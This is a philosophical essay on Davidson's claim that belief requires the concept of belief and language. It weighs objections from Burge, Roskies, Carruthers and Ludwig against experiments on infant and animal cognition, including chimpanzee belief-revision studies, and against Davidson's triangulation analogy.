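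The review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the light reaching the retina could have many different causes. A small thing nearby and a large thing far away, for example, can produce the same image. The visual system still represents only one of these possible causes, partly through perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies greatly. A plate looks round even from an angle, and a friend walking away does not seem to shrink. For Burge, the perception of the plate is about the plate, not the light on the eye, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. He contrasted this with an amoeba's sensitivity to light, where describing the amoeba's state as accurate or inaccurate would explain nothing. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) summarises his view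 as the claim that representations by nature have conditions of correctness and first appear in perception.

Burge held that the visual system follows its rules without representing them, much as the solar system follows Kepler's laws, so the perceiver does not have to know how it works. He thought that Davidson and several other twentieth-century philosophers had missed this. They assumed that a creature can represent objective things only if it can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible, such as the difference between appearance and reality. Burge called this assumption "hyper-intellectualizing". It implies that young children and animals cannot perceive their surroundings.

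Burge claims that perception can be accurate or inaccurate without the perceiver grasping objectivity at all. He can therefore accept an objection that a defender of Davidson might raise, that constancies do not amount to a grasp of objectivity. In a dream, for example, a tree can seem to stay the same size while the dreamer walks toward it, and nobody would call the dreamed tree objective.

It is less clear whether the point applies to belief as well as perception. On Burge's account, perception picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, but it is not belief because it involves no concepts and is not propositional. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz complains that Burge removes intellectual requirements from perception but keeps them for everything else, since Burge ties belief to general abilities for logical reasoning. Davidson could therefore accept everything Burge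 says about perception and still keep his own premise about belief.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a jumping spider scans its surroundings and then takes a complicated but efficient route to its prey, often losing sight of the prey on the way. It seems natural to suppose that the spider still represents where the prey is. This state is hardly perception while the prey is out of sight, but it guides the spider's movements and becomes false if the prey moves. If the spider can be in such a state without the concept of belief, Davidson has to explain why a full belief requires that concept. He cannot just say that beliefs can be false, because the spider's state can be false too.

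### Three readings of "concept of belief"

How much Davidson required of a believer depends on what he meant by the concept of belief. Roskies considers demanding, minimal and intermediate readings, and argues that Davidson's argument fails on all three, though not always at the same premise.

On the demanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it can ascribe false beliefs to others and understands how someone could come to have them. Psychologists usually check this with false-belief tests, and children fail the standard versions until they are about four. But children of two and three say things like "I want the green monkey!" and "I think the ball is under the bed". They follow what people tell them and talk about what they and others want. It is very hard to believe that they have no beliefs. So on this reading the second premise is false, and the counterexamples can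 talk. Roskies adds that the philosopher Kristin Andrews has used autistic people as counterexamples to Davidson. Some psychologists think the standard tests are too hard for reasons unrelated to belief, and that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. Roskies replies that if they are right, the third premise is false instead, because those infants have the concept without language.

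Davidson held that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between an infant without thoughts and a child with them, so he might put the toddlers somewhere in between. That answer is not very convincing for a three-year-old who says she thinks the ball is under the bed and then crawls under to get it. A better answer is that the tests require more than he did. Roskies agrees that nothing in Davidson's writings commits him to the demanding reading, and points out that small children already interpret speech, which Davidson thought a believer had to do.

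On the minimal reading, having the concept means understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks Davidson intended this reading, since he treated the concepts of belief and objective truth as almost the same thing and used surprise as the sign of both. Davidson can hardly have meant a logician's definition of truth, because most people have beliefs without ever learning one. This reading makes the second premise much more plausible, but the third less so. Infants and monkeys look longer at outcomes that break their expectations, and Roskies counts this as surprise. A child without words might be surprised in this way by comparing a mental picture of some hidden objects with what it now sees, and trusting its eyes over the picture.

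Roskies and Carruthers both reject Davidson's argument, but their objections are in tension. Roskies accepts that a surprised creature has a minimal concept of belief but denies that the concept requires language. Carruthers denies that surprise involves the concept at all. If Carruthers is right, an infant's surprise doesn't show that it has the concept, so it is no evidence against the third premise. It would count against the second premise, but only if we already accept that the infant has beliefs. A mechanism like the one Carruthers describes could also compare a mental picture with a scene and favour the scene, so this ability seems insufficient for a concept of belief.

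On the intermediate reading, a creature must be able to attribute representational states to itself or others, but need not understand false belief. Roskies thinks this reading is still ambiguous. If attributing any state with content is enough, such as seeing or not seeing some food, then there is growing evidence that some primates qualify, and the third premise is false. If the creature has to attribute beliefs as such, the third premise may be true, since Roskies found no compelling evidence in 2015 that animals do this. But then the second premise lacks support, because Davidson never explained why a creature would need this ability in order to believe anything.

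Having a belief might require the concept of belief because a believer must be able to think of itself as a believer. Roskies objects that a creature would have to be able to believe things before it could have beliefs about its beliefs. This objection is not decisive, because two things can depend on each other without either coming first, as buying and selling do. Davidson described the propositional attitudes as "a matched set", and he could say that beliefs and beliefs about beliefs arise together, but he would still have to show that they cannot arise separately.

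### Mistakes of one's own

Davidson also defended the premise without mentioning surprise, in *Thought and Talk*. He said that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and that this requires grasping the contrast between truth and error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Moser with a 1983 version of the argument that also avoids the appeal to surprise. Carruthers's account of surprise does not answer either version.

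The idea has some appeal. When a map is wrong, the people who trusted it have made a mistake, but the map has not. For a false state to be an animal's own mistake, and not just something observers can mark as false, it seems that the animal must be able to treat it as a mistake. On this view, a state that its owner could never recognise as mistaken is more like a wrong map than a belief.

Burge's work contains a good reason not to equate an animal's mistakes with whatever leads it into trouble. An alarm system for predators may go off far too often and still benefit the animal, for instance by making it stronger and more agile, even though the false alarms are inaccurate.

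A better reply is that "recognise as mistaken" is ambiguous. It can mean giving up a state when the evidence goes against it, as the dog does if it leaves the oak for the maple, or it can mean judging that the state was false. The comparison with the map supports only the first, weaker requirement, because a map cannot correct itself. Davidson's defender can fairly respond that giving up old information is not enough for belief, since a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature and a thermometer believes nothing. So a believer must do more than update. But the further requirement could be the flexibility that Starzak and Newen describe in rats, and neither the map nor the thermometer gives us a reason to think it must be the concept of belief.

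Roger Fellows defended Davidson's argument in 2000, while admitting that it had not won wide acceptance and was open to serious criticism. Fellows says that if Mary believes there is a bone on the lawn, she literally believes it, even if she is mistaken. If her dog Fido rushes up to a piece of bone-shaped plastic, the best explanation may be that he believed there was a bone, but Fellows denies that Fido literally believed it. This is close to Davidson's point about the heat-seeking missile. It is a fair warning against taking such explanations literally, but it does not explain what Mary has that Fido lacks. Fellows gave further arguments that the difference lies in having the concept of belief and interpreting what others say.

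David Beisecker thought that Davidson's defence of the premises was too compressed to be convincing and that Fellows had not repaired it. He also doubted the strategy of giving the concept of belief special importance. This doubt seems reasonable, because people seldom use the concept when deciding what to think about the world. Someone wondering whether the cat is in the oak considers what they saw and where cats usually go. They need the concept of belief to explain why the dog is barking at the wrong tree, or to ask whether their own reasons were good. A creature with only first-order states, which are about the world and not about minds, could do neither. Davidson's premise implies that such a creature could not have an opinion about the cat either, but the appeals to surprise and the possibility of error do not establish this.

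## Do animals notice and correct their own mistakes?

Davidson's second premise implies that an animal with beliefs can, in some sense, grasp that it has got something wrong. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, counts Davidson among the philosophers who think genuinely rational thinking involves reflecting on, evaluating and correcting one's thoughts. Psychologists have looked for similar abilities in infants, monkeys, dogs and chimpanzees.

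It is hard to say what such experiments could prove. If an animal corrects itself while thinking only about the world, it is a counterexample to the second premise only if what it corrected was a belief, which Davidson would deny. If it does think about its own beliefs, it challenges the third premise instead. So for each result, the question is how little we need to assume about the animal's mind to explain what it did.

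### Looking longer at the wrong number

In *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), the psychologist Karen Wynn tested infants of about five months, 32 of them in the first experiment. Half saw a doll. A screen then hid it, and the infants watched a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they saw either two dolls or only one. In the one-doll case, someone had secretly removed the other through a hidden door. The infants looked longer at the single doll. The other half started with two dolls and saw a hand remove one, and they looked longer when two dolls were still there. In a later experiment, infants who had seen one doll join another looked longer at three dolls than at two, which suggests that they expected exactly two.

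The simplest rival explanation doesn't involve expectations about number. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks pointed out in 2002 that in Wynn's first experiment the impossible outcome always matched the display the infant had seen at the start, so an infant that just preferred looking at something familiar would behave the same way. Infants might also look longer at three dolls than at two because there is more to see. Some laboratories also failed to reproduce the effect. But *Babies and Math* (2017), a meta-analysis by Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, combined 12 studies with 550 infants and found a reliable but modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

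Animals show a similar pattern. Marc Hauser and colleagues reported in 1996 that free-ranging rhesus monkeys looked longer when one aubergine plus another made only one. Harvard University later found Hauser responsible for misconduct in other research, but Laurie Santos and colleagues got the same result in 2005 with lemons and four species of lemur. The lemurs also looked longer at one lemon of twice the normal size than at two ordinary lemons, so they were not just keeping track of the amount of lemon. Rebecca West and Robert Young tested 11 pet dogs with treats in 2002, and the dogs looked longer when one treat plus another made one or three than when it made two.

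If the familiarity explanation fails, these subjects had some expectation and registered that what they saw conflicted with it, but they need not have done more than that. Carruthers's surprise mechanism would make them look longer just by drawing their attention to the conflict. Infants' later behavior fits this account rather well. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed either to pass through a solid wall or to float in the air. The infants then investigated the car, tending to bang it on things if it had seemed to pass through the wall and to drop it if it had seemed to float.

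### Declining the test

Looking times are a poor guide to whether an animal has any sense that it can be wrong, because the animal doesn't have to decide anything, as it does in uncertainty tests. In the best-known uncertainty test, reported in Robert Hampton's *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), two rhesus monkeys worked at a touchscreen. Each trial began with a picture, followed by a delay. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey then chose between two symbols, one for taking a memory test and one for skipping it. In the test, the monkey had to pick out the picture from a set of four, and it earned a peanut if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. If it skipped the test, it got an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

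Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they tended to skip the ones they would have failed. Hampton also ran occasional trials with no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and both monkeys skipped the test far more often on these trials. They chose before the four pictures appeared, so they can't have been reacting to a set that looked difficult. That makes Hampton's design better than most earlier ones, in which an animal could learn to avoid the particular sights or sounds that had failed to earn it food.

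A first-order explanation is still possible. A monkey can learn to touch one symbol when a picture comes to mind after the delay and the other when none does, much as it could learn to touch one symbol when a light is on. Or a faint memory may produce only a weak expectation of a peanut, so that the monkey prefers the guaranteed pellet. Carruthers has defended explanations of this kind since 2008. On any of them, the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory, which is metacognition in a loose sense, but the monkey need not represent itself as remembering or forgetting anything.

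Information-seeking tests have the same problem. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) put a reward in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view of the subject and sometimes not. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children about two and a half years old were more likely to bend down and look through the tubes before choosing if they had not seen where the reward went. They may have known that they didn't know where it was, but an animal that wants food and doesn't know where it is will usually search for it, and it need not be thinking about its own ignorance when it does.

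Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, came closer to Davidson's question by having the animals choose first. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter then offered to exchange its contents for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. In a second experiment they never saw the hiding, and they accepted more often when there were more hiding places.

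The title describes this as recognising that a guess could be wrong, but an estimate of whether the food is in the chosen cup would be enough to explain it. If a chimpanzee treats the food as having a one in two chance of being there, a certain piece that is more than half as good is the better option. With more hiding places, the chance falls and the exchange becomes more attractive. The chimpanzee can be uncertain about where the food is without having any view about its guess.

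### Strong and weak evidence

None of these studies required an animal to drop a well-supported view because the evidence for it had turned out to be bad. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees would do this in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science*. They ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, with between 15 and 23 chimpanzees in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

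In the first two experiments, the experimenter hid food in one of two boxes, gave the chimpanzee a clue in favour of one box, and let it choose. The experimenter then gave it a clue in favour of the other box and let it choose again. Seeing the food through a window in the box was strong evidence, and hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box was weak evidence. But a rattle is better evidence than a few crumbs lying nearby, so it was the strong clue in some trials that Krywko (2025) describes in *The evolution of rationality*.

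The chimpanzees mostly switched boxes when the weak clue had come first and mostly stayed with their first choice when the strong clue had come first. If they had simply followed the latest clue, they would have switched every time, and if they had simply stuck to their first choice, they would never have switched. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, gives the figures for the 15 animals tested. The order of the clues had a large effect in both experiments (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, each with one degree of freedom), and a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Jan Engelmann, who led the research with Schleihauf, told Krywko that the animals followed the evidence about 80 per cent of the time across the five experiments, and that about 18 out of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

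Schleihauf and colleagues compared these choices with a formal model of rational belief revision, which predicts that an animal will change its choice only if the new evidence is stronger than the old. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box. A rattle favours the left box by 3 to 1, and a glimpse of food favours the right box by 20 to 1. Together they favour the right box by 20 to 3, whichever clue comes first. So an animal that hears the rattle first should choose the left box and then switch after the glimpse, while an animal that gets the glimpse first should choose the right box and stay with it after the rattle.

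These odds concern where the food is. The calculation doesn't refer to beliefs, or to evidence as evidence, so a creature could follow the model perfectly with first-order states alone. The researchers recognized this. In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Engelmann said that beliefs can change "without really thinking about the evidence", and he told Krywko that many other animals would probably pass the first two tests.

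The third experiment added a box for which there was no clue. After giving strong evidence for one box and weak evidence for another, the experimenter took away the box with the strong evidence. The chimpanzees usually chose the box with the weak evidence over the one with none, so they had remembered the weaker clue, not just which box was best. But relative odds can still explain this choice. If the boxes have relative weights of 20, 3 and 1, removing the first leaves odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the box that rattled.

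In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees got a second weak clue for the box they had passed over. Either the experimenter shook the box again, which gave no new information, or they heard another piece of food drop into it. They were more likely to change their choice after the new sound. Schleihauf and colleagues take this to show that the animals distinguish new evidence from repetition. But the animals may just attend less and less to any repeated sound, or they may prefer a box into which two pieces of food have gone to a box with one. Either explanation would account for the extra switching without assuming that the animals think about how evidence supports a conclusion.

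### The picture of the apple

The fifth experiment is the important one, and Engelmann told 404 Media that nobody on the team really expected the chimpanzees to pass it. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports two versions of the experiment, with 22 chimpanzees. In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed that the chimpanzee had been looking at a picture of an apple glued to a screen. In the comparison trials, the screen was transparent, so the earlier evidence still held. In the sound version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have caused the rattle but a leaf couldn't, so the rattle was still as good a sign of food after the chimpanzee saw a leaf.

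The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect did not differ significantly between sights and sounds (χ² = 0.11, p = .743). Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process".

The leaf makes it unlikely that the animals were just reacting to an experimenter taking something out of the box, or assuming that a box with one object in it holds nothing else. The similar result with the picture means that a learned dislike of stones doesn't explain everything either.

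### A changed mind about the food, or about the evidence?

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of evidence against a belief. Overriding evidence supports the opposite belief. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, give the example of someone who seems to remember that there are tomatoes in the pantry, looks, and finds none. That person can change their mind without considering what the evidence is or how strong it is. Undermining evidence shows that something was wrong with the original grounds for the belief, such as an unreliable source, without directly supporting the opposite belief. Melis and Blakey think responding to it is more demanding, because one has to identify the original evidence and judge that it was probably misleading. Melis and Monsó had already used this distinction in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* to argue that some animals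 respond to reasons reflectively.

If the stone is undermining evidence and their view is right, the fifth experiment settles the matter. Little criticism of the experiment has been published, but the most pointed concerns whether the stone is undermining evidence. In a footnote to *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) argue that the new evidence overrode the chimpanzees' earlier evidence by making it irrelevant, whereas undermining evidence would only have cast doubt on it.

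The footnote extends a criticism that Niederl and Virányi make of earlier studies. In one of these, dogs followed a person who pointed to the box with food, then saw the same person point to empty boxes. Afterwards they were less willing to follow that person's pointing, though they still followed a stranger's. The dogs may have judged the person unreliable, but each empty box was also overriding evidence in its own right, and repeated disappointments could have weakened the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food. In another study, chimpanzees saw a large and a small grape through lenses that reversed their apparent sizes, and they learned to pick the one that looked smaller. Niederl and Virányi think a simple rule, learned from getting the wrong grape a few times, could explain this too. As long as an animal learns that a source is bad by being disappointed by it, we cannot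 tell from the animal's behaviour whether it evaluates the source or has merely come to dislike it. *Nonverbal Rationality?*, a study of two-year-old children, dogs and pigs, also gives some reason for caution, since it found that their responses to unreliability were unselective, though to different degrees.

This criticism seems weaker against the chimpanzees than against the dogs, because the stone did not come after a run of disappointing rattles from the same box. An animal could perhaps learn over several trials to leave any box that a stone came out of, and its behaviour on the first trial would be the best check on that. But the rule would also have to cover glued pictures, and the animal would have to recognise when the rule applies.

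A better objection is that responding to the stone doesn't require thinking about evidence, even though the stone did undermine the evidence. In another example with invented numbers, food is equally likely to be in box A or box B. A box with food in it always rattles. One box in ten has a stone in it, whether or not it also has food, and a stone always makes a box rattle too. Box A rattles, which favours A by 10 to 1. A trail of peanuts leads to B and favours it by 2 to 1, so the overall odds are 5 to 1 for A, and the chimpanzee picks A. The experimenter then takes a stone out of A. The stone would have made the box rattle with or without food, so the rattle no longer favours either box, and the trail leaves the odds at 2 to 1 for B. If a leaf comes out instead, the odds stay at 5 to 1 for A.

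The stone is undermining evidence in the textbook sense, since by itself it gives no information about where the food is. Yet an animal could respond to it correctly just by working out what made the noise. Statisticians call this inference explaining away, and all the variables in it concern food, stones, sounds or peanuts.

But that is much more than having a changed estimate of where the food is. A chimpanzee that had stored only the resulting odds, 5 to 1 for A, could not know how far to lower those odds when the stone appeared. It has to remember that the box rattled and connect the rattle with its possible causes. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the research, made a similar point to Live Science. He said that the animals were "keeping track" of the original information, and that this experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two do not.

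Engelmann's description of the result is compatible with the first-order account. In a thread about the paper, Engelmann (2025) wrote that chimpanzees explicitly represent the evidential relation, which he described as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. But the connection between an apple and a rattle is a fact about apples and boxes, and a chimpanzee can represent it without thinking of the rattle as its evidence for anything. When Engelmann put the chimpanzee's reasoning into words for 404 Media, he began with "I used to believe food was in there". Those words go beyond the data, because a chimpanzee that thought "There was a rattle, but the stone made it" would make the same choice.

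Engelmann could reply that the first-order account has become so elaborate that it is no longer the simple one. He said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Simplicity is a poor guide here, because nobody knows whether it is harder for a chimpanzee's brain to keep a small causal model of some boxes or to represent its own reasons. Neither account is therefore the default, and the claim that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence metacognitively remains one explanation among others. In the same article, Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition at Johns Hopkins University, sensibly accepted that the animals reflect in some way while remaining agnostic about what their reflection contains. He thought they might reason mainly in pictures.

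### What the results say about the concept of belief

On Roskies's minimal reading, an animal needs only to understand that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. Looking times are evidence of this understanding only if Roskies, and not Carruthers, is right about surprise. Hampton's monkeys and the chimpanzees that gave up their guesses behave as if they understand that they might be wrong, but a memory or an estimate of varying strength would produce the same behaviour. An animal that only kept track of odds could also pass the first four experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues.

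The chimpanzee's response to the picture of the apple is the best evidence for the minimal concept. The chimpanzee mistook the picture for food, found out what it really was, and gave up the choice it had based on that mistake. We would expect roughly this behaviour from an animal without words that understood that things may not be as it took them to be. The first-order account also explains the behaviour, so the evidence supports the minimal concept but is not conclusive.

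On the intermediate reading, a creature must be able to attribute representational states, such as seeing, to itself or others. The most relevant study involves a competitor. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes it alongside the others, but it is not among the five experiments in the *Science* paper, and in November 2025 Krywko reported that the team was still running a study of how chimpanzees respond to each other's choices. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. They could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when they could not see what the evidence was. They changed their choice more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round (z = 2.02, p = .043). They seem to have given weight to what another animal had seen. But the result only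 just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and a habit of following well-placed animals would also explain it.

Niederl and Virányi propose a test that would make such habits a less likely explanation. An animal learns separately that food lies at the end of two tunnels, that one is opaque and the other transparent, and that a certain person competes for food. Then, for the first time, it has to choose a tunnel while the competitor watches. If it prefers the opaque tunnel on this first trial, it cannot have learned that habit from earlier trials of the same situation. The preference might still show only that the animal knows what the competitor can see, but that would be enough for the weaker form of the intermediate reading.

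None of these experiments supports the demanding reading, because none required an animal to expect someone else to act on a false belief.

The fifth experiment is still a problem for a defender of Davidson, however the chimpanzees' behavior is explained. If rejecting the picture requires a minimal concept of belief, then chimpanzees have that concept without language, and the third premise is false on the minimal reading. If it requires only first-order states, then those states can combine several clues, preserve the link between each clue and its likely cause, and change when the cause turns out to be something else. Davidson could continue to deny that these states are beliefs, but he could no longer say that they are too rigid. If his only reason were that the chimpanzees lack the concept of belief, he would be assuming the second premise in order to defend it.

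## Does the concept of belief require language?

If the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island understood that they had been wrong about the picture of the apple, Davidson's third premise is false, at least on the minimal reading. Davidson would have resisted this conclusion, because he thought that only a creature that talks with others can have the idea of being wrong. But in 1982 he said he was less sure how to prove this claim than he was about the rest of his argument.

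### Bolted to the earth

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that talking with others would show that a creature grasps the contrast between what it believes and what is the case. Two people who disagree about whether the cat is in the oak must have the same cat and oak in mind, and each must think the other is wrong. So anyone who can take part in such a conversation has the idea of a shared world that either speaker can be mistaken about.

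That makes language sufficient for the concept of belief. The third premise is that language is necessary, so Davidson also had to show that a creature can't get the idea of objective truth in any other way. He admitted that he did not know how to show this, and said only that he had no idea how else anyone could get it. He then offered an analogy "in place of an argument".

A person bolted to the earth could see which direction a tree is in but couldn't work out how far away it is, because a single line of sight is compatible with any distance. Davidson went further and said that this person could give no content to the question of where the tree is. Someone who can move about can find the distance by triangulation, as surveyors do. If the ends of a baseline are b metres apart, and the lines of sight from the two ends make angles A and B with it, the tree's distance from the baseline is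 b / (cot A + cot B). With a baseline of 100 metres and two angles of 80 degrees, the tree is about 284 metres away.

Davidson suggested that we get the idea of objective truth in a similar way. Two creatures take the place of the two ends of the baseline, and language replaces the baseline itself. The creatures gain the idea of how things are, regardless of how either of them thinks they are.

The analogy makes it plausible that the idea of error requires two viewpoints, but it gives no reason to think that it requires two creatures. A surveyor can walk to the far end of the baseline instead of relying on a colleague there. The bolted person in Davidson's story is limited by being unable to move, not by being alone. Davidson said that objectivity comes from "another sort of triangulation", one that takes two creatures, but the analogy doesn't explain why a second creature is needed.

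Davidson stated the conclusion more firmly in later essays. In *Epistemology Externalized* (1991) he wrote that only communication can provide the concept of objectivity. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge*, from the same year, he gave the example of a sunflower that turns toward a lamp as if it were the sun. We can say that the sunflower has made a mistake, but it can't think so itself. To explain how people can think that they are mistaken, Davidson drew on Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. Unless speakers share a language, nothing distinguishes correct from incorrect uses of a word. Davidson reasoned that if only communication can provide a check on words, then only communication can provide a standard of objectivity anywhere else.

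That last step is poorly supported. Perhaps a word has a correct use only because there are other speakers, but this doesn't apply to a creature without words. Whether such a creature is right to expect food in the left box depends on where the food is.

*The Emergence of Thought* explains more clearly how other creatures might introduce the idea of error. Some monkeys give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond suitably to each. A creature that has learned to connect another's reactions with things in the world will expect an eagle when it hears the eagle call, and sometimes there will be no eagle. For Davidson, these occasional failures introduce the possibility of error. But expectations can also fail when no other creature is involved. A monkey that has learned that a certain kind of shadow means an eagle will sometimes see the shadow when there is no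 eagle. Davidson did not think failed expectations were enough for the concept of error. He added that the creatures also need language to make judgements about the world, though he said in that essay that he was assuming this connection between language and thought.

### The steps that carry the argument

Because Davidson gave an analogy, his readers have had to supply the argument. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it roughly as follows.

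1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, or of objective truth.
2. To have the concept of error, a creature must have a use for it, which means that something in its experience and behaviour must give it scope to apply the concept correctly.
3. A creature has a use for the concept of error only if it shares a language with another creature and is, or has been, in communication with it.
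4. So a creature has the concept of error only if it has communicated in a shared language (from 2 and 3).
5. So a creature has the concept of belief only if it has communicated in a shared language (from 1 and 4).

If the concept of belief requires language, and having a belief requires the concept of belief, then thought requires language. Ludwig identifies steps 2 and 3 as the crucial ones.

Step 2 seems too strong in two ways. It requires a creature to have used the concept, but having a concept is an ability, and a creature can have an ability it has never used. It also requires correct use. Ludwig imagines a brain in a vat whose experiences are just like an ordinary person's. The brain never encounters a real object, but it seems to be in as good a position as anyone to have the concept of an object, since its experience gives it the same reasons to apply the concept.

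Neither point helps a creature that cannot speak. The weakest version of step 2 requires only that a creature be able to apply the concept of error when its experience seems to call for it. If only talking with others could call for it, the creature must still be able to talk, even if it has never met anyone to talk to. Davidson's claim about language therefore depends on step 3.

### The man on the hillside

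Ludwig's first counterexample to step 3 involves only one person. She thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside and walks toward him. Two minutes later she sees a small, withered tree where she thought the man was. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, because one is about what was there earlier and the other is about what is there now. They conflict only when combined with her other beliefs, such as that withered trees do not take root in a few minutes and that men do not turn into trees. To be consistent she has to give up one of these beliefs, and the obvious one is that there was a man.

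Here one person provides both viewpoints by moving, just as a surveyor can. The example doesn't show that she has the concept of belief because, as Ludwig points out, she can restore consistency without it. For instance, she can conclude that the thing on the hillside was a tree all along, which is a thought about the hillside rather than her mind. But if she does have the concept, she can use it to explain that she set out to meet a man because she falsely believed one was there. According to Step 3, only communication can provide such a use, so the example counts directly against it. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) adds the example of someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble, and rechecks the figures.

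Davidson could object that the walker starts with beliefs about men and trees, which he thought required language. That would be fair if the example were meant to prove that a solitary creature can think. But it is only meant to test step 3, which is part of an argument that creatures without language have no beliefs. If Davidson has to assume that conclusion to defend the step, the argument gives nobody else a reason to accept the conclusion.

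### A second viewpoint without conversation

Even if the idea of error did require two creatures, they might not have to talk. Ludwig also suggests that one creature could work out another's point of view from its behaviour, as people do when they explain the barking of Malcolm's dog by a false belief. Davidson doubted that our words could fit a dog's thoughts. Ludwig replies with Davidson's own comparison of ascribing thoughts to measuring temperature, where 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same warmth. If a dog's thoughts have less structure than ours, there may be many equally good ways to report them, but this doesn't mean there is nothing to report.

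The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection that Robert Lurz made in 1998. On the encyclopedia's reading, Davidson thought that a creature gets the idea of objective facts by comparing its own beliefs with those of others, which requires ascribing beliefs to them. Davidson's points about opacity and holism are supposed to show that ascribing beliefs requires language. Lurz replied that these points show at most that we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to creatures that cannot speak, not that we can't do it, and people do it all the time. To compare its beliefs with another's, a creature only has to ascribe beliefs, whether or not it is justified.

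Lurz is right to distinguish ascribing a belief from being justified in ascribing it. A sailor who thinks the sea is angry has no good reason to think so, but he is still using the concept of anger. Ellis makes a similar point about believers in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, arguing that what an interpreter must do to ascribe beliefs correctly doesn't by itself show what it takes to have them.

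Lurz's next step is less secure. He argued that if people can ascribe beliefs from nonverbal behaviour, Davidson's points about opacity and holism don't rule out an animal doing so too. But the people who ascribe a belief to Malcolm's dog can talk, so the example doesn't show that a creature without language could ascribe one. Ludwig's suggestion has the same gap. Still, Davidson needed to explain what the observers' language contributes when the evidence is a barking dog, and his points about opacity and holism don't explain it.

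Roskies doubts that triangulation requires speech rather than some kind of joint action. Davidson accepted that animals can triangulate in a simple way, as when two lionesses hunting a gazelle watch both the gazelle and each other, and each adjusts to what the other does. He could answer Roskies that acting differently is not the same as disagreeing. Lionesses that go in opposite directions may be cooperating perfectly, whereas two people who say "It went left" and "No, it didn't" are clearly taking opposite views of the same thing. But speech may only make disagreements easier to recognise.

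Roskies has another objection that is harder to answer. A creature can contrast its own viewpoint with a second creature's only if it already sees that creature as part of the outside world. Otherwise the second creature's reactions are just more of what the first experiences. So a creature seems to need some idea of an objective world before it can triangulate, in which case it can't get that idea from triangulating. Davidson held that knowledge of the world and knowledge of other minds depend on each other, so he would deny that either has to come first. His position may be consistent, but it doesn't explain how anyone gets the idea of objectivity, which triangulation was supposed to explain.

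### Which cause is the thought about?

The story of the bolted person is about how a creature could have the idea of error. In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson also used triangulation to address what makes a thought about one thing and not another. A dog that hears a bell whenever it is about to eat soon salivates at the sound. It seems obvious that the dog is responding to the bell, but it would salivate in the same way if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same pattern, or if someone stimulated the right nerves. These nearer causes produce the response more reliably than the bell does. Similarly, we need to explain why a child who learns to say "table" is responding to tables and not to patterns of light reaching the eye.

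Davidson's answer involves an observer. The child responds to different tables in similar ways. The observer finds the tables similar to one another, and likewise the sounds the child makes near them. If we draw one line from the child toward the cause of its response, and another from the observer toward the cause of theirs, the lines meet at the table. Davidson took this common cause to be what the child is responding to. He thought that without a second creature there would be no fact about what the child was responding to, not even an undiscoverable one.

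The argument so far does not depend on speech, since the lines from the dog and a human observer meet at the bell without the dog saying anything. Davidson also acknowledged that this picture does not show that the child, the dog or even the observer has the idea of an object in a shared space. To reach his conclusion about language, he added that a speaker must have a concept of what they are responding to, that this requires knowing that someone else has the same thing in mind, and that two people can know this about each other only by communicating. He called these remarks "hasty".

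Ludwig doubts that adding an observer solves even the first problem. Suppose two people watching the news cry out at the same moment. The second viewer helps rule out whatever is happening inside the first viewer's eyes. But the common causes of their cries still include the picture on the screen, the signal in the cable, the activity in the studio, and the distant event being reported. We can't just choose the nearest common cause, because the viewers are probably thinking about the event, not the screen.

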